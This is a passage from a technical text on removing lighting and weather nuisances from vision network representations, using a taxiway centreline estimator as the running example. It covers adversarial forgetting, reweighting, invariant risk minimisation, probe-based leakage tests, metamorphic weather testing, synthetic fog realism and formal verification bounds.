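The adversary's score is even less informative when the nuisance is correlated with the task. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) analyses a case where the nuisance and task labels agree on the examples nearest the decision boundary. The adversary can then be as accurate on a code that still contains the nuisance as on one that doesn't. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) also used a fresh classifier to recover attributes that were supposed to have been removed, and explains such leakage by limited adversaries and by correlation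 between the attributes and the target.

### Adversarial forgetting

*Invariant Representations through Adversarial Forgetting* (Jaiswal, Moyer and colleagues, 2020) encodes all the information about an input in one representation, then masks the part that reveals the nuisance.

1. An encoder computes a full code h, and a decoder rebuilds the image from it.
2. A second network, the forget gate, computes a mask m from the image, with a value between 0 and 1 for each component of h.
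3. The program multiplies h by m, component by component, to get z. A predictor estimates the offset from z.
4. A discriminator predicts the nuisance from z. Its gradient changes only the forget gate, so the encoder stays free to store everything.

All the networks except the discriminator minimise

L_pred + ρ L_rec + δ L_adv + λ Σ mᵢ(1 − mᵢ).

The first two terms are the errors in the estimate and in the rebuilt image. The third compares the discriminator's output with random nuisance labels instead of the true ones, which favours masks that keep the discriminator from predicting the nuisance better than chance. The last term is zero when every mask value is 0 or 1. To keep the discriminator strong, the team trained it on the true labels and updated it ten times for each update of the rest of the model.

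A newly trained two-layer probe then scored at chance for the lighting in the face photographs and the direction of the chairs, and within 0.1 points of chance for the angle of the rotated digits. Probe accuracy had stayed well above chance on all three tests for the labelled method in the earlier comparison, which is equivalent to domain-adversarial training here. Task accuracy also rose, to 95% on the faces, 84% on the chairs and 99.1% on the digits.

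These gains did not extend far beyond the 45 degrees of rotation used in training. Accuracy fell to 86.3% at 55 degrees and 73.0% at 65. DSF did about as well at 65 degrees without nuisance labels, so labelling the angle did not extend the range of rotations the model could handle.

Masking a component also doesn't always remove its information. A later layer can undo multiplication by 0.01, so the information is lost only if the mask value is zero or noise swamps what remains. Jaiswal and colleagues rely on ordinary rounding errors for that noise. A designer who needs a stronger argument that the information is gone could set small mask values to exactly zero. Even then, the pattern of zeros may reveal the light, because the gate computes the mask from the image.

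### Varying the nuisance on purpose

Augmentation adds altered copies of each training image, such as brighter or hazier ones, with the same offset label. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes it as "feature removal", since it makes a predictor less sensitive to whatever the alterations change. Augmentation keeps the error similar under the alterations used, but the code may still contain the brightness because the loss does not penalise storing it.

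*Unified Adversarial Invariance* calls this robustness by inclusion: the network learns the right answer for each variation it has seen but does poorly on others. According to the paper, methods that exclude the nuisance from the code should cope better with unseen variations. The results for the digits at 65 degrees suggest that exclusion also has a limited range.

The alterations must also suit the task. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz randomly flip and crop ordinary photographs, which doesn't change the name of the object shown. On a taxiway, a horizontal flip makes an aircraft left of the line appear to be right of it, so the program must reverse the sign of the offset. Cropping and then resizing a picture moves the line across it.

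Simulator randomisation goes further by sampling a new sun angle, cloud type and rainfall for each image, independently of the aircraft's position. This makes I(y;n) = 0 by construction, and the offset labels are exact. Fremont and colleagues used nearly this method to retrain TaxiNet, which removed its dependence on time of day and cloud. Such a result applies only to conditions that the simulator can render, so lens flare remains untested if the simulator renders it badly or not at all.

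A simulator or a repeated drive can also supply matched pairs, two images x and x′ from the same position in different light. A consistency loss uses them directly:

L = L_pred + λ ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖².

If the second term reaches zero, the code stays constant when the light changes at a recorded position. This is stronger than I(z;n) = 0, which allowed a code to flip between bright and dim light. But it holds only for the positions and lights in the pairs, so pairs taken at noon and midnight do not constrain the code at dusk.

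This loss can be misleading in two ways. The network can cut the penalty a hundredfold by dividing every component of the code by ten, then undo the change by multiplying by ten in the next layer. Comparing the two offset estimates, in metres, instead of the codes avoids this. Real pairs may also be misaligned. If the night drive ran 0.3 metres left of the day drive, the loss trains the network to ignore a real shift of 0.3 metres. To correct for this, the loss can penalise the gap between the difference in the estimates and the difference in the measured offsets.

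### Reweighting a correlation away

None of this helps directly with the earlier example, in which the recording crew's driving made light and side agree in 90% of images. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, correct such data by giving each image the weight

p(y) / p(y|n).

| Image | Share of the data | Weight | Share after weighting |
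|---|---|---|---|
| Left, bright | 45% | 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56 | 25% |
| Right, dim | 45% | 0.56 | 25% |
| Left, dim | 5% | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 | 25% |
| Right, bright | 5% | 5 | 25% |

A network that relies only on the light now scores 50% instead of 90%. However, averages over 10,000 images with these weights are only about as precise as averages over 3,600 equally weighted ones. Weighting cannot make up for a combination that never occurs in the data.

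Reweighting alone can leave features that mix the offset with the nuisance. Suppose one measurement equals y − n plus noise and another equals y + n plus noise. Both help to predict y even when n is independent of it, but their relationship to y changes if the correlation between y and n changes in service. Their sum cancels n and is safe. The second step of the method, nuisance-randomised distillation (NuRD), therefore looks for a code that maximises

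E[log p(y|z)] − λ I((y,z);n)

on the reweighted data. The penalty makes the offset and the code jointly independent of the nuisance. Puli and colleagues prove that predictions from such a code are never worse, on average, than ignoring the image, however strongly y and n are correlated in service. The most informative of these codes is the best for every such correlation at once. The proof assumes that only the relationship between y and n changes, and that the same offset in the same light still produces the same distribution of images.

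In the experiments, a correlation in the training data reversed in the test data. For the three image tasks, it held 90% of the time in training and 10% in the test. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Task | Nuisance | Ordinary training | NuRD, reweighted | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated measurements | a number | 39 | 58 | 62 |
| Coloured digits | colour | 10 | 75 | 75 |
| Water birds and land birds | background | 66 | 83 | 90 |
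| Pneumonia in X-rays | hospital source | 37 | 61 | none |

For the digits, the reference is the best score possible without the nuisance. For the simulated measurements it is the best linear code, and for the birds it is a network trained on balanced data. On data like the training set, the method scored lower than ordinary training (85% against 91% for the birds), so it is the wrong choice if the correlation will last and the team wants to exploit it.

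The bird and X-ray images had no labels for the background or the scanner, so the team used the border of each image as the nuisance. On a taxiway, a strip of sky might serve the same purpose, because it shows the light but not the painted line. The network needs the strip only during training. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) extends this idea by using deliberately corrupted images to stand in for the nuisance.

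Puli and colleagues also tried generating balanced images instead of reweighting real ones. Classifiers trained on the generated images scored 68% on the digits and 41% on the X-rays, the latter worse than guessing. On real photographs of birds, they did no better than chance. The image generators were trained on small datasets and differ from a flight simulator, but the failure is a reason to use real images to test any network trained on synthetic ones.

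### Learning across environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires a label for the environment in which each image was recorded, such as the survey campaign, but not for the lighting. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues look for a representation for which the same final predictor is optimal in every environment.

Let +1 and −1 stand for the two sides. Suppose a worn line indicates the correct side 75% of the time in both campaigns, while the light agrees with the correct side 90% of the time in the first and 80% in the second. Using the light alone, the estimate with the lowest squared error is 0.8 times the light's value in the first campaign and 0.6 times in the second. Using the line alone, it is 0.5 times the line's value in both, so only the line gives the same best predictor in both campaigns.

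Finding such a code exactly is hard. The practical version multiplies the network's output f by a number w and minimises, summed over environments e,

R_e(f) + λ (dR_e(wf)/dw at w = 1)²,

where R_e is the average error. For half the squared error, the derivative is the average of f(f − y), which is zero when rescaling the output would not help. An estimate of 0.8 times the light passes in the first campaign but gives 0.64 − 0.48 = 0.16 in the second, and the penalty rises.

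In an experiment with coloured digits, colour predicted the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test. Test accuracy was 17.1% with ordinary training, 66.9% with IRM and 73.0% for a network given greyscale images. Arjovsky and colleagues also prove that, for linear models, a representation that works across enough varied environments works across all environments. The number required grows with the number of inputs, but two were enough in many of their experiments.

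*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) later showed that the practical version can fail in almost the same setting. In its example, the equivalent of the line is right 90% of the time, and the light agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 75% in the other. An estimate that uses both the line and the light can then pass the rescaling test in both environments. When the light agreed only 10% of the time, this estimate had a loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for the line alone. All three estimates still gave the same side, but with different confidence, which would matter to a controller that acts on the size of the estimate. The fault can persist even with infinitely many environments.

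Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that for nonlinear problems IRM can fail catastrophically unless the test data resemble the training data, although IRM was meant to handle test data that differ. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) adds that large training batches can leave IRM stuck in poor solutions, and that testing in a single new environment can give a misleading measure of invariance. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), IRM did no better than ordinary training on another set of coloured digits, while converting the images to greyscale worked perfectly. If engineers can remove a nuisance from the input without altering the line, they should do that first.

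### Comparisons with ordinary training

To compare methods fairly, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks on seven image collections, each divided into domains such as photographs and sketches. They hid one domain at a time for testing. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives newer figures for four of the collections. The table shows average accuracy in percent on the hidden domains, and figures in the same column can be compared.

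| Training | 2020, seven collections | 2026, four collections |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.0 | 59.8 |
| Domain-adversarial | 66.4 | 52.2 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 52.2 |
| CORAL (matches the mean and covariance of codes) | 67.2 | 58.1 |
| SAGM (a newer method) | not included | 61.9 |
| Ordinary, with a DeiT-S transformer encoder | not included | 61.9 |

How the settings were chosen explains part of the disagreement with earlier results. On coloured digits, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0% with settings chosen using images from the training domains. With settings chosen on the test domain, the scores were 70.2% and 58.5%. A vehicle team cannot tune λ for weather it has never recorded, and it can train on any weather it has recorded.

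These averages are consistent with the results for NuRD. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in all but one of the collections, the domain changes how images look but probably not how they relate to their labels. NuRD had an advantage where a known correlation reversed. A specialised method is therefore most promising when engineers can identify a correlation in their recordings that will not hold in service.

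### Pretrained encoders and driving images

Changing the encoder can matter as much as changing the loss. In the 2026 figures, ordinary training with the transformer matched SAGM. But on wildlife photographs from different camera sites, it scored 42.0%, compared with 47.2% for the older ResNet-50 encoder, so the gain may not carry over to a new camera position.

The DINO family of encoders learns from images without labels. *S3VD* (2026) describes the training as matching the features that two networks compute from altered views of the same image. This is a consistency loss on a very large scale. DINOv2 learned from 142 million images, according to *Dino-Diffusion Modular Designs Bridge the Cross-Domain Gap in Autonomous Parking* (2025), which uses it for camera-based parking. That paper calls training on diverse weather the most effective approach to changing conditions, but uses a pretrained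 encoder because recording enough weather for every task would cost too much.

A special loss helps less with such encoders. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) tested CLIP, an encoder trained on images with text, and several DINO encoders on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Giving the network information about the style tended to help less as the encoder grew. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) kept a pretrained encoder fixed and found no consistent gain from IRM or two similar losses, but its own adaptive method gained more than two points on each of three benchmarks. When the team fine-tuned the whole network and held out photographs, ordinary training scored 95.1%, IRM 95.2% and the new method 95.0%. Photographs resemble the encoder's original training data, which left little room for improvement.

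Results on driving images support the same conclusion. *ICM* (2026) takes a network that labels each pixel as road, person and so on, and adapts it from clear-weather streets to fog, rain, snow and night. Putting a DINOv3 encoder into an existing method already gave a much stronger baseline. The new training method then beat earlier approaches by more than 1.9 points.

Weather tags also make it possible to train a separate network for each condition, but in *LiDSeg* (2026) one shared encoder beat such networks by up to 12 points at night. Several small networks averaged about 76 in fog and 55 at night on labelling pixels, scored by the overlap between predicted and true regions. From fog to night, the score fell only from about 97 to 94 for road, but from about 67 to 39 for people. An average over conditions or object types would hide these differences.

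None of these driving and parking systems estimates an offset from a centreline. Higher accuracy in bad weather does not show that the encoder's code contains no information about the weather. The baseline is still a pretrained encoder with varied training data, and a team should add an invariance loss only if it improves on that baseline in conditions held out from training.

### Matching the method to what is known

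| What engineers know about the nuisance | Method | Invariance gained and its range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it varies in the images | Information bottleneck, UAI, DSF | |
| It may be an unlabelled shortcut | Nuisance-extended bottleneck | |
| Its value for every image | Label given to the decoder | |
| A tag on each image, unrelated to the offset | Domain-adversarial training, adversarial forgetting | The code hides the tag from the adversary used, in the tagged conditions |
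| How to imitate it by altering an image | Augmentation | Similar errors across the alterations used |
| How to vary it alone in a simulator | Simulator randomisation, with a consistency loss | Similar errors, and a steady estimate at each position, across the simulated range |
| Real images from the same place in different conditions | Consistency loss | A steady estimate at the recorded positions and conditions |
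| A tag or image region, correlated with the offset in training only | Reweighting, then distillation (NuRD) | Protection if the correlation changes, for combinations present in the data |
| Only that its correlation with the offset differs between recordings | IRM, checked against ordinary training | One predictor suited to all recordings in theory, with no dependable range in practice |

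## Measuring whether the nuisance is gone

None of these training methods guarantees that the finished network ignores the nuisance, so engineers have to test it. For a centreline network and changing light, they can run four tests in this order:

1. **Probe the code.** Freeze the encoder and train a new classifier, the probe, to predict the light from the code z.
2. **Change only the light.** The offset estimate should stay the same.
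3. **Change only the offset.** The estimate should change by the same amount.
4. **Test in conditions left out of training.** For example, train on morning, noon and afternoon images and test at dusk.

### Probing the code

Suppose the test set has 2,000 images, divided equally among morning, noon, afternoon and dusk. A probe that guesses is right 25% of the time, with a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0097, or about 1 percentage point. A score of 26% is therefore consistent with guessing. A score of 40% is about 15 standard errors above chance, so the code contains information about the light.

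This calculation assumes independent images that the probe has not seen in training, but neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. If the 2,000 images come from only 20 recordings, the standard error could be close to 10 points. A probe trained on other frames from the same recordings could also score well by recognising the place. Engineers should therefore assign whole recordings to either training or testing.

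The probe's cross-entropy gives an estimate in bits. It is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the probe gave to the true light condition. Apart from sampling error, no probe can achieve a cross-entropy below H(n|z), so

I(z;n) ≥ H(n) − cross-entropy.

Here H(n) is 2 bits, so if the probe's cross-entropy is 1.7 bits, the code holds at least about 0.3 bits of information about the light. If the losses on individual images have a standard deviation of 1 bit, the standard error is about 0.02 bits, so the 0.3-bit difference is unlikely to be due to chance. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) interprets probes in general as lower bounds on mutual information.

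Accuracy alone gives a weaker bound because it doesn't measure how confident the probe was. Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to information, gives a lower bound of only about 0.08 bits for 40% accuracy.

The test images should show every light condition equally often at every offset. If light and offset were correlated, even the ideal code z = y would carry information about the light.

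### When the probe finds nothing

A cross-entropy of 2 bits shows only that the code holds at least 0 bits about the light, which is true of every code. Like a weak adversary, a probe may be too simple to find the information, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. A linear probe, introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), would find no information about the light in the earlier code where only the product of two components reveals it.

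*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present from whether a linear classifier can read it. Researchers who study how a network organises information often prefer simple probes, because a powerful one may learn the task itself. This is not a problem for a leakage test, because if a large probe can predict the light in new images from z alone, z contains that information, however hard it is to extract.

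Engineers should therefore try several kinds of probe. *DirectProbe* (2021), a study of language representations, used classifiers ranging from linear models to two-layer networks and trained each ten times from different starting points. Engineers can also test a probe by adding a known signal to the code. If the probe can't find 0.3 bits of added information about the light, its failure on the original code is weak evidence that the information is gone.

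Estimating mutual information directly from samples does not solve the problem. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that a lower bound estimated from N samples cannot be much larger than ln N nats if it must hold with high confidence for every distribution. Such estimators typically compare true pairs of code and image with mismatched pairs. If none of 2,000 mismatched pairs looks like a true one, we can conclude only that accidental matches are rarer than about 1 in 2,000, which corresponds to 11 bits. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the mutual information, as *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) also explains, so confirming 40 bits would take about a trillion samples.

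This limit hardly matters for four light conditions, because a code can hold at most 2 bits about them, but it does matter for I(z;x), the code's total information about the image, which can be hundreds of bits. Achille and Soatto's bound on unlisted nuisances also requires an upper limit on I(z;x), and these estimators provide only lower limits. The upper limit has to come from the encoder's design, such as the known noise in a variational bottleneck.

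*Formal Limitations* suggests estimating two entropies by cross-entropy and subtracting one from the other. The method gave more realistic values in the paper's experiments, but each estimate is an upper bound, so their difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The probe test avoids this problem because the designer chooses how often each light condition occurs and therefore knows H(n) exactly.

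### Changing only the weather

Software testers use metamorphic tests when they don't know the right answer but do know how two answers should be related. For example, a program that computes sines should give sin(−x) = −sin(x) for any x. For the centreline network, the relation is

|ŷ(x′) − ŷ(x)| ≤ ε,

where ŷ is the estimated offset, x and x′ show the same scene in different weather, and ε is a tolerance such as 0.1 metres. The test does not require the true offset. Engineers should count cases where the new weather hides the line separately.

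Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, brought this method to driving networks. They tested three high-ranking entries from a competition to predict steering angles from camera images, run by the online school Udacity. They added fog and rain with Photoshop filters and made simpler changes, such as altering the brightness. They counted an error when

(angle on the edited image − human label)² > λ × average squared error on the original images.

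With λ = 5, the tool reported 4,448 errors in fog and 741 in rain. One network accounted for 4,112 of the fog errors. The team checked all 6,339 reports by hand, including those for other edits, and judged 130 to be false alarms.

These counts depend heavily on the tolerance. Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced rain errors from 6,133 to 63. The rule also allows larger errors from a less accurate network. On the paper's scale, where 1 stands for 25 degrees, one network had an average squared error of 0.06, so λ = 5 allowed an error of nearly 14 degrees. A taxiway team should base the tolerance on the vehicle's requirement, for example as a fraction of TaxiNet's 1.5 metres.

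In *DeepRoad*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) objected that DeepTest's images looked fake, with rain that was only lines drawn over the picture. When a network fails on such an image, the fault could lie with either the network or the test. They trained an image generator on YouTube videos of heavy snow and hard rain, then used it to add that weather to clear driving images. They compared the network's steering angles on the clear and converted versions of each image. This isolates the effect of the weather, but a network that is equally wrong on both versions still passes. The table gives the number of images on which the steering angle changed by more than the tolerance.

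| Network | Snow, 10° | Snow, 40° | Rain, 10° | Rain, 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Newer tools use diffusion models, which can edit a picture from a written instruction. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) excluded edits that would change the correct driving action, which left 52 kinds of scene. A taxiway team likewise needs to exclude edits that move or erase the centreline.

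### Changing only the offset

A network that reports an offset of zero for every image passes every weather test, because its estimate never changes. This is an extreme case of excessive invariance, and engineers can expose it by changing only the offset. In a simulator, they can fix the light, heading and position along the taxiway, then move the aircraft from 3 metres left of the line to 3 metres right in half-metre steps. A graph of the estimate against the true offset should have a slope of 1. With a slope of 0.5, the network would report an aircraft 2 metres off the line as only 1 metre off.

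Engineers should repeat the test in each lighting condition. A network might be accurate at the centreline in any weather but underestimate large offsets at dusk. Weather tests that use only well-centred images would miss this error.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that a driving network made little use of its camera images when planning. Blanking every image disabled its perception module but barely affected the paths it planned, while changing the recorded speed affected them greatly. Such a planner would look very robust to fog because its paths barely depend on the images. A network given only the car's own motion and a driving command planned paths that were on average 0.35 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.37 metres for the camera-based network. Cars were driving straight in 73.9% of the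 data, so continuing as before was usually right.

### Seeing a hazard without braking

A probe can show that information is in the code, but not that the vehicle uses it. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, October 2026) measured both in Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning and then plans a path. The team built pairs of simulated scenes that differed only in whether there was a stationary obstacle in the lane.

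A linear probe of the model's visual representation detected the obstacle almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998. Yet in every scene with the obstacle 8 to 12 metres ahead, the model planned a path that hit it. Over all distances, the model often braked too late, and 58.1% of its planned paths hit the obstacle. At sites with a new layout and appearance, 65.0% did.

The plan depended mostly on the car's recent speed. Removing the speed history changed the planned forward motion about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. In another test, the team turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane. The share of written explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

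The model could brake. When the team used the obstacle's exact position to guide the path generator, without retraining it, the share of paths that hit the obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5% at the original sites and from 65.0% to 6.0% at the new ones. In all the remaining collisions at the original sites, the obstacle was 8 metres ahead, where a car or truck left too little room to stop.

The team then replaced the exact position with readouts, small models trained to detect the obstacle and estimate its distance from the visual representation. A simple readout that pooled information from the whole picture worked less well when the appearance changed.

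| Readout | Sites | Hazards found | Average distance error | Paths that hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | original | 81% | 2.20 m | 13.4% |
| Pooled | new | 55% | 3.28 m | 28.6% |
| Keeps spatial layout | new | 81% | 2.21 m | 11.7% |

The better readout used the same representation as the pooled readout, so the representation still held much of the information that the pooled readout had missed. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is gone. In a second simulator, which rebuilds scenes from real recordings, the detector trained in the first simulator could no longer distinguish scenes with the hazard from scenes without it. Retraining the detector in the second simulator restored detection, but it still had trouble distinguishing stopped vehicles from moving ones.

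All the hazards were simulated. Cercola and colleagues treat their probes only as evidence that the information was available. Other experiments in the study changed one input at a time and showed what the model used.

Information about a nuisance can be present in z without affecting the estimate. If a probe finds 0.3 bits about the light, the later layers may not use them, and the estimate will then pass the weather test. The remaining information is still a reason for caution, because those layers might use it in conditions nobody tested, or after retraining. Similarly, the steering may not depend on the offset even if a probe can read it accurately from z.

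### Conditions held out from training

The first three tests cover only conditions that engineers can record or render. Holding out a whole condition during training shows how well the training method generalizes to a new one. For a taxiway, the team could train four networks, each without one of the four light conditions, and test each on the condition left out of its training. The final network would train on all four, so these scores measure the training method rather than the final network.

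Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, ran this kind of test on five object detectors. They trained the detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from the BDD100K dataset and tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night images from the ACDC dataset. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box enough. The last four columns show the percentage drop from the clear-weather score.

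| Detector | Clear score | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0 | 29 | 24 | 58 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0 | 25 | 23 | 53 |
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0 | 24 | 24 | 54 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0 | 19 | 16 | 50 |
| DETR | 0.28 | 3 | 35 | 24 | 63 |

Night was by far the hardest condition for every detector, but the exact figures are less certain. The score gives cars, buses, trucks and people equal weight, and the night images contain only 22 trucks, so a quarter of each night score depends on those 22. For cars alone, the score dropped 22% to 34% at night.

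The clear and foggy images come from different collections, so the places, cameras and traffic changed along with the weather. Easier scenes could have hidden the effect of the fog, so the near-zero drop in fog does not show that fog is harmless. Testing on ACDC's clear images too would have helped separate the effect of the weather from that of the change of collection.

A percentage drop can also mislead when comparing detectors. Faster R-CNN kept the largest share of its clear-weather score, but YOLO11m had the higher average in bad weather, 0.51 compared with 0.45.

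Corruption benchmarks alter existing images instead, so the scene stays the same. *DRIVE-C* (2026) applies 12 types of corruption, at five levels of severity, to real driving footage. *RESBev* (2026) trains on five types, including fog and excess brightness, and also tests on five held-out types, including snow and darkness. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026) reports results on altered and naturally degraded footage separately, because a performance loss on altered images does not measure performance in real weather.

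### Synthetic weather as evidence

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks that do well on synthetically corrupted images also do well in real weather. They took many networks, all trained on the same clear images to label each pixel of a street scene, and compared their scores on 15 synthetic corruptions with their scores on ACDC.

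| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All ACDC conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing networks overall. This does not hold for every condition, since synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. Correlation also does not measure the size of the error. Every network could do far worse in real snow than in synthetic snow, and the correlation would still be high if their ranking stayed the same.

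The fog in that study was a generic image filter. Physical simulation starts from the distance d to each point in the scene. By Koschmieder's law, a pixel of brightness J becomes

J·t + A(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd),

where A is the brightness of the fog and β its density. If visibility is 100 metres, defined as the distance at which 5% of contrast remains, β is about 0.03 per metre. A centreline 0.4 brighter than the tarmac would then appear 0.30 brighter at 10 metres and only 0.09 brighter at 50 metres.

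The result depends on accurate distances. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) criticise older fog simulations for leaving distant areas clear and adding blue or green tints. Their method corrects both faults, and people preferred its images to an established method's in 93% of comparisons. But when they trained detectors on this fog and then fine-tuned them on real fog at the usual learning rate, the detectors retained patterns learned from the synthetic images that hurt their performance. Raising the learning rate tenfold reduced the problem, and the best detector scored 0.0117 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than one trained on real fog alone.

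Night is harder to simulate by formula. *FlyAwareV2* (2025), a drone dataset, points out that a realistic night image needs lit streetlamps, headlights and windows, which depend on what is in each picture. A night image of a taxiway would likewise need the edge lights and the aircraft's own lamps.

Image generators can add such details. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) used six methods to add fog, rain, snow or night to 40 clear photographs. Three vision-language models then judged whether each result looked real and kept the scene intact. The models accepted the image in 95% of verdicts for the best generator, Qwen, and 26% for the best rule-based library. For night alone, the figures were 96% and 16%.

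 Those rates average the three judges, who often disagreed, and Ruck and colleagues did not check them against human opinion.

The rule-based edits looked unrealistic but left the scene's content unchanged. When the judges rejected one of Qwen's images, it was usually because the content had changed, which is the more serious fault in a metamorphic test. If a generator redraws the centreline half a metre to the left, a correct network will appear to fail, and one that ignores the line will appear to pass.

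Synthetic images are therefore more useful for finding faults than for showing that none exist. An engineer can inspect a failure on an edited image and try to reproduce it on a real taxiway. A pass in synthetic fog supports a claim about real fog only if synthetic and real fog produce similar errors, which the team has to check with real recordings at surveyed positions. *FogDrive* (2026), which describes a simulated dataset with three fog densities, likewise recommends validating any result on real measurements before applying it to real fog. Real fog recordings are scarce because fog is rare, and *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025) notes that few public driving datasets include it. A team may have to wait for fog, or exclude dense fog from the operational design domain until it has the recordings.

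## Proving properties of the trained network

A test checks only the images it uses, while a proof can cover infinitely many. A proof about a network f has the form

for every image x in the set X, the output f(x) lies in the set Y.

For an aircraft 2 metres left of the line, Y could be all estimates between −2.3 and −1.7 metres. X should contain every image the camera could take from that position in any permitted light and weather.

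### The specification problem

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* that, to verify an image-based controller for a taxiing aircraft, engineers would have to define every pattern of pixels that looks like a runway. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) had the same difficulty with roads and found it practically impossible to define a bend to the right as limits on pixel values.

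Letting every pixel take any value avoids the problem but makes X far too large. When Cheng and colleagues started from that set, they always got counterexamples that experts rejected because no camera would record them, such as images without texture. Researchers therefore use one of four substitutes.

| Set of images | How engineers describe it | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes to a recorded image | A limit on the change to each pixel | Most changes in light and weather |
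| Named changes to a recorded image | A range of brightness, blur or camera position | Other changes and other scenes |
| Images from a generative model | Ranges for the vehicle's position and a few other numbers | Real images that the model cannot produce |
| Images that a trained detector accepts | Labelled examples | Images that the detector wrongly rejects |

*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) defines a classification as safe if no permitted change within a small region around the image changes the label. The paper's tool divides the region into small steps and searches it exhaustively, so under the paper's assumptions it finds a misclassification if one exists. The method also assumes that a person would give every image in the region the same label.

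These regions are usually too small to include a change in the weather. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes image problems in which each pixel may change by at most 1/255 to 8/255 of its range, depending on the problem. Brightening a whole picture by 5% of the range changes every pixel by about 13/255. A limit of 13/255 would include that change, but also every noise pattern of that size, so the network would have to withstand far more than a change in brightness.

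A network is easier to verify against a specific change, such as brightening, than against arbitrary changes to individual pixels. Brightening an image adds the same number b to every pixel, which engineers can represent as an extra layer in front of the network. The verifier then has one input, b, instead of 76,800 pixels.

Camera movement is harder because the change in each pixel depends on the scene. The competition's MetaRoom problems use indoor scenes stored as dense three-dimensional point clouds. They give the lowest and highest value that each pixel reaches within a tiny range of camera movement, for example 0.01 millimetres either way or 0.00025 degrees. Covering one metre of movement in a single scene would take 50,000 such ranges.

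*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) also builds its image sets from geometry. The method needs the vehicle's true state, a model of its motion and a scene that divides into separate objects. A simulator provides these, but according to the paper, a real vehicle would need further guarantees.

### Bounds on a small network

Once X has a description, the verifier has to bound the network's output over all of it. Consider a network with two inputs, a signal a from the painted line and a brightness b. Its output is

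ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b),

where ReLU(s) equals s if s is positive and 0 otherwise. Let a lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and b between −0.2 and 0.2. Both a + b and a − b are then at least 0.2, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and the output is exactly 2a. The output ignores brightness and lies between 0.8 and 1.2.

Interval propagation computes a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. Here a + b and a − b each lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so the computed output range is 0.4 to 1.6. The method is sound because the true range lies inside this one. But the bounds are too wide, because the method combines b = 0.2 in one neuron with b = −0.2 in the other, and b can have only one value at a time.

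Linear bound propagation keeps a formula for each neuron instead. Adding a + b and a − b cancels b and leaves 2a, which gives the true range of 0.8 to 1.2.

The output range alone does not prove that the network ignores brightness, because a network with output 1 + b has the same range. To prove invariance, the verifier has to bound the difference between the output and 2a. Linear bounds give a difference of exactly 0, while interval bounds only place it between −0.8 and 0.8.

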